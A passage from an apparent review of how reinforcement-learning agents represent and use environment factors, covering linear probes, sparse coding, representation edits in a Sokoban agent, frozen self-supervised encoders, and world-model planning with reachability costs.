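Linear probes have another weakness, which appears when familiar factors occur in new combinations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, study representations that hold more factors than they have coordinates. This is possible if only a few factors are active at a time. Suppose an arena can contain a magnet of strength a, wind of strength b and sand of stickiness c, each between 0 and 1, but never all three. The encoder stores two numbers:

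(a − c, b − c).

In training, magnets and sand each occur only with wind, so the first number is a if there is a magnet and −c if there is sand. A probe can therefore identify strong magnets perfectly by checking whether the first number exceeds 0.5. In an arena with a magnet of strength 0.9 and sand of stickiness 0.6, the code is (0.3, −0.6), and the probe wrongly classifies the magnet as weak. The code still determines the magnet's strength, however. The negative second number means that there is sand, and the positive first number means that there is also a magnet. Wind cannot also be present, so c is 0.6 and a is 0.9.

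Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a test with simulated factors, leaving some combinations out of training. With up to 500 factors, a linear probe was right about 83% of the time on the new combinations. Sparse coding, which runs a new search on each input for a small set of factors that explains it, reached 92% after learning from data how the factors were mixed. When given the true mixture, it reached about 97%. With many more factors, learning the mixture became too hard, and sparse coding fell behind the probe.

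A probe can fail on new combinations even when the information is present. A policy network may fail on them too, because it has to produce an action in a single pass, without a search. Sparse autoencoders, which also work in a single pass, had no consistent advantage over the linear probe in these experiments. The data did not come from reinforcement-learning agents, so it is unclear how much the problem affects them.

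### Editing the representation

A direct way to test whether a policy uses an encoded factor is to change the representation as if the factor had changed and see whether the action changes too. Allchin did this with the hidden states of automata. If a policy uses a ball's mass, it should push harder when the representation of a light ball is changed to resemble that of a heavy one.

Editing a representation along a probe's weights can make a policy appear to use a factor that it ignores. Suppose an encoder stores mass m and an irrelevant colour c as (m + c, c), and the policy's push equals the second number, which is the colour. The best probe for mass subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the representation raises the encoded mass but also lowers the encoded colour by 1, so the push changes by −1, as if the policy responded to mass. A heavier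 ball of the same colour would change only the first number, and the push would stay the same. A safer direction for the edit is the average difference between the representations of heavy and light balls that match in other respects.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) thoroughly tested edits on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The agent's recurrent network processed each position three times before every move. It learned from reward alone for 250 million steps, with no auxiliary loss or explicit model of the game.

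For each square, linear probes predicted the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that a layer of the network stored for that square. These probes did far better than probes on the raw observation, so the network had evidently computed much of the plan. The decoded plans also became more accurate when Bush and colleagues gave the agent more time to compute by making it wait five steps before acting.

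For the edits, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" at squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The routes were for the agent in some levels and for a box in others.

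| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar length worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. The probes' vectors worked much more often in every layer, which is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes decode.

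The Sokoban agent learned decodable information, and learned to use it, without any self-supervised loss. Finding the same in an agent trained with CURL or SPR would therefore not show that the loss was responsible. The comparison is limited because the Sokoban agent received a symbolic grid and never had to extract anything from pixels. The probes also decoded the agent's own future moves and their effects, which are more closely tied to its actions than a ball's mass or a floor's friction.

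### Policies that work from frozen encoders

Another test is to train an encoder without reward, then train a policy on its features without letting the reward change the encoder. A high score means that the features contain what the task requires in a form the policy can use, but the test doesn't identify which factors those are. Because the policy has its own hidden layers, random features may also be good enough on some tasks, so this test also needs the random-encoder baseline.

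Earlier attempts to train an encoder this way, including one with CURL's loss, scored worse than end-to-end training, in which the reward also shapes the encoder. Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC). ATC is an InfoNCE loss that matches an observation with one from a few steps later in the same episode, after randomly shifting both images. It does not use actions or rewards.

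In one set of experiments, the encoder learned from ATC while the agent was playing, and a block on the gradient kept the reinforcement-learning loss from reaching it. The results depended on the environment:

- On six DeepMind Control tasks, the agents did about as well as with end-to-end training or better. They learned much faster on a pole-balancing task with rare rewards.
- In a DeepMind Lab maze, ATC did slightly worse than end-to-end training at first. It did better once Stooke and colleagues trained it more often on scenes followed by larger rewards, but this version is not entirely reward-free.
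- In a laser-tag game where the purely reward-trained agent never scored, the agent with the ATC encoder learned to play.
- On Atari, ATC matched end-to-end training in five of eight games. It fell short in the others, most clearly in *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, where using ATC as an ordinary auxiliary loss alongside the reward did improve scores.

In a second set of experiments, Stooke and colleagues trained encoders on recordings of partly trained agents and then froze them. ATC matched or beat end-to-end training on all four control tasks and beat it in three of four Atari games. It also did at least as well as CURL's loss on the control tasks, which suggests that matching observations from different moments captures more of what a policy needs than matching two crops of one moment. The earlier problem with *Breakout* did not recur, possibly because the recordings included skilled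 play from the start.

The *Breakout* encoders also show that an encoder can do well on its training task without focusing on the ball. One encoder that led to poor play identified matching frames mainly by the paddle. When training used random shifts and included neighbouring moments among the negatives, the encoder focused near the ball, as a reward-trained encoder did. Most of the frozen ATC encoders picked the right match from hundreds of candidates more than 90% of the time, but Stooke and colleagues found no strong link between this accuracy and how well the agent later performed relative to end-to-end training. Random shifts often lowered the accuracy while raising the game score.

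*Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2021) pretrained encoders on recorded Atari play with three losses, together called SGI: SPR's self-prediction, inverse dynamics, and a loss that teaches the network how to reach states in the recordings. The recordings came from agents at various stages of learning, but pretraining ignored the game's rewards. An agent then had 100,000 steps to learn each of 26 games with reward. The table compares ways of treating the encoder during that second stage.

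| Encoder | Median human-normalised score | Mean | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.343 | 0.565 | 3 |
| Pretrained, then trained at the usual rate | 0.429 | 0.845 | 8 |
| Pretrained, then frozen | 0.499 | 0.971 | 8 |
| Pretrained, then trained at a hundredth of the rate | 0.679 | 1.149 | 9 |

The frozen pretrained encoder beat one trained from scratch with both the reward and self-prediction, so features learned without reward can be very useful to a policy. But the frozen encoder had a large data advantage, because it had already trained on 3 million steps per game. Training the pretrained encoder at the usual learning rate was worse than freezing it, and Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that early gradients damaged its features. A very low learning rate worked best, so the frozen features were good but not ideal for the task.

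In SGI's experiments, an encoder pretrained only with self-prediction collapsed, and its agent had a median score of 0.009. Pretraining with inverse dynamics alone gave 0.411, and combining the two objectives gave 0.629. ATC did not collapse and produced more varied representations than SGI, but the SGI team's own version of ATC had a median score of only 0.204. Variety in a representation evidently doesn't guarantee that a policy can use it.

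### Ranking encoders with a probe for reward

If probes for the right quantity could predict an agent's later score, researchers could evaluate encoders without training an agent on each. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) tested two such linear probes on nine Atari games. One predicted whether a reward occurred in the current state, and the other predicted which action a fully trained agent would take. The encoders had been trained mainly with variants of self-prediction, in most cases combined with inverse dynamics. Zhang and colleagues froze the encoders and trained an agent on each for 100,000 steps, with ten runs per game.

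Across the nine encoders in the paper's results table, the reward probe's F1 score has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the agents' interquartile mean game score. The encoder with the lowest F1, 52.7 out of 100, led to a game score of 0.24, and the one with the highest, 70.3, led to 0.96. Small differences in F1 were less informative, as encoders with F1 scores of 67.4 and 67.7 led to game scores of 0.50 and 0.83.

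The probe for the expert's action predicted game scores less well. Zhang and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.57 with the median game score and 0.39 with the interquartile mean. The encoders differed by only 5 points on this probe, against nearly 18 on the reward probe, so noise could easily change their order. The choice of action also matters little in many Atari states, so failing to predict it may not hurt the agent.

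This is better evidence than the correlation in the sliding-puzzle study by de Oliveira and colleagues, where success at the task could have improved the representation. Here the encoders were fixed before any agent trained on them. But the encoders differed in several ways at once, including size. Reward also isn't an environment factor like mass or position, and a representation can make it easy to predict by recording a distinctive flash on the screen. Zhang and colleagues add that the probe can't rank encoders where reward is too easy to predict, for example because it arrives at every step.

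### Good prediction without good planning

Some agents have no policy network and choose actions by planning with a latent world model, which predicts future representations. The agent receives an image of the goal, encodes it as z_g, and looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted final representation ẑ is closest to it. The quantity to minimise is

C = ‖ẑ − z_g‖².

The planner therefore uses a fixed distance instead of a learned policy, and information can be easy to decode but almost useless to it. Suppose the representation is (10x, 0.1y), where x is the position of an object and y the position of the robot's hand, both in centimetres. A linear probe recovers both exactly. But an error of 1 cm in the object's position adds 100 to C, while an error of 2 cm in the hand's position adds only 0.04. A policy network could correct the scale in its first layer, but this planner can't.

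Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, examine a different mismatch in LeWorldModel, a small world model that uses the same Gaussian penalty as LeJEPA. A goal just behind a wall may be close in the latent space but many steps away by the shortest route. The model also learns to predict only one step ahead, but the planner looks further ahead by feeding the model's predictions back into it.

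Their remedy, RC-aux, trains the model on its own predictions over several steps. It also trains a small network R to estimate whether one state is reachable from another within h steps. If the second state came Δ steps after the first in the recorded data, the correct answer is yes when h ≥ Δ and no otherwise. These labels can be too pessimistic, since a shorter route may exist that nobody recorded. The planner then minimises

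C · max(m, 1 − λR),

where m is a small positive number and λ sets the influence of R. With λ = 0.85, a path through a door with C = 4 and R = 1 has a cost of 0.6. A path that stops at the wall with C = 1 and R = 0 has a cost of 1, so the planner chooses the door.

The table gives success rates over 250 episodes per task. For a fair comparison, the ordinary LeWorldModel received extra training too.

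| Task | LeWorldModel | With RC-aux |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| Reaching with an arm | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| Navigating around a wall | 52.8% | 83.6% |
| Moving a cube | 72.8% | 76.0% |

Most of the gain on the wall task came from training, not from the new planning rule. With the original distance as the cost, multi-step prediction alone raised success from 52.8% to 69.6%, reachability alone to 60.0%, and the two together to 74.8%.

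RC-aux hardly changed the results of the physical probes. For example, the error in locating the block fell from 0.021 to 0.020. Li and colleagues ran these probes only on the block-pushing task, the one task where RC-aux did not help. The results therefore can't explain the gains on other tasks, although they would fit the idea that RC-aux makes positions more useful to the planner without making them easier to read.

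*Supervise What Decides Success*, published in October 2026, reports that linear regression on LeWorldModel's representation located a robot's hand with a median error of 3.2 cm in a cube-stacking task that requires the hand to finish within 2 cm of its goal. The paper adds an auxiliary loss that makes the quantities in the success criterion linearly readable from both the current and the predicted representations. Training on all of these quantities raised success by 5.05 percentage points on stacking, 3.5 on pushing a block and 3.4 on moving a cube. It made no significant difference on a task with a coffee pod, although training on the pod's position alone raised success by 3.9 points.

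The stacking results become more revealing when split by what each trial required. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Positions used in the loss | All trials | Only the hand had to move | A cube had to move too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | −1.3 | +5.9 | −8.2 |
| Cubes | −0.4 | −7.9 | +6.8 |
| Both | +5.1 | +9.1 | +1.2 |

Training on the cubes' positions also made the hand easier to locate in the final predicted representation, with the median error falling from 1.47 to 1.13 cm. Yet the robot did worse on trials where only the hand had to move, so the planner evidently made poorer use of the more accurate information about the hand.

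Poor scaling, as in the example of the hand and the object, may not be the whole explanation. In the earlier case where a frozen encoder's readout improved but stacking success fell, rescaling the distance in two ways did not restore the success rate. Each result in the table comes from one training run per model, and the five stacking models trained on both positions improved by 1.35 to 11.35 points. As with DSReg's sparse controllers, the results may also not carry over to ordinary policies, which can adapt more freely to the form of a representation.

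### Comparing edits with and without the loss

None of these studies made the same edit in agents that differ only in the auxiliary loss. Bush and colleagues edited an agent trained without an auxiliary loss. Allchin edited policies trained with and without such a loss, but not in matched pairs. The frozen-encoder studies compared scores without testing which factors the policies used.

A suitable experiment could use balls of two masses that need different pushes. The experimenter would train a group of agents with SPR's loss and an otherwise identical group without it, then pass the same recorded images through every encoder. For each encoder, let d be the average difference between the representations of heavy and light balls with the same position and velocity. Adding d to a light ball's representation z should make the policy π push harder, and one could measure its use of mass as

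U = [π(z + d) − π(z)] / (a_heavy − a_light),

where a_heavy and a_light are the best pushes for the two balls. If these are 4 and 2, and the edit raises the push from 2 to 3, U is 0.5. A policy that ignores mass has a U of zero.

A higher U in the agents with the loss would show that they rely more on mass, but not that this is why they learn faster. The experimenter could test that by training more agents of both kinds while continually removing information about mass from their representations. They would have to recalculate d as each encoder changed and use a nonlinear probe to check that no other trace of the mass remained. Suppose agents normally score 600 without the loss and 800 with it. If removing the information lowered these scores to 500 and 510, nearly all of the loss's benefit would depend on that information. If it lowered them to 500 and 700, the benefit would come from something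 else.
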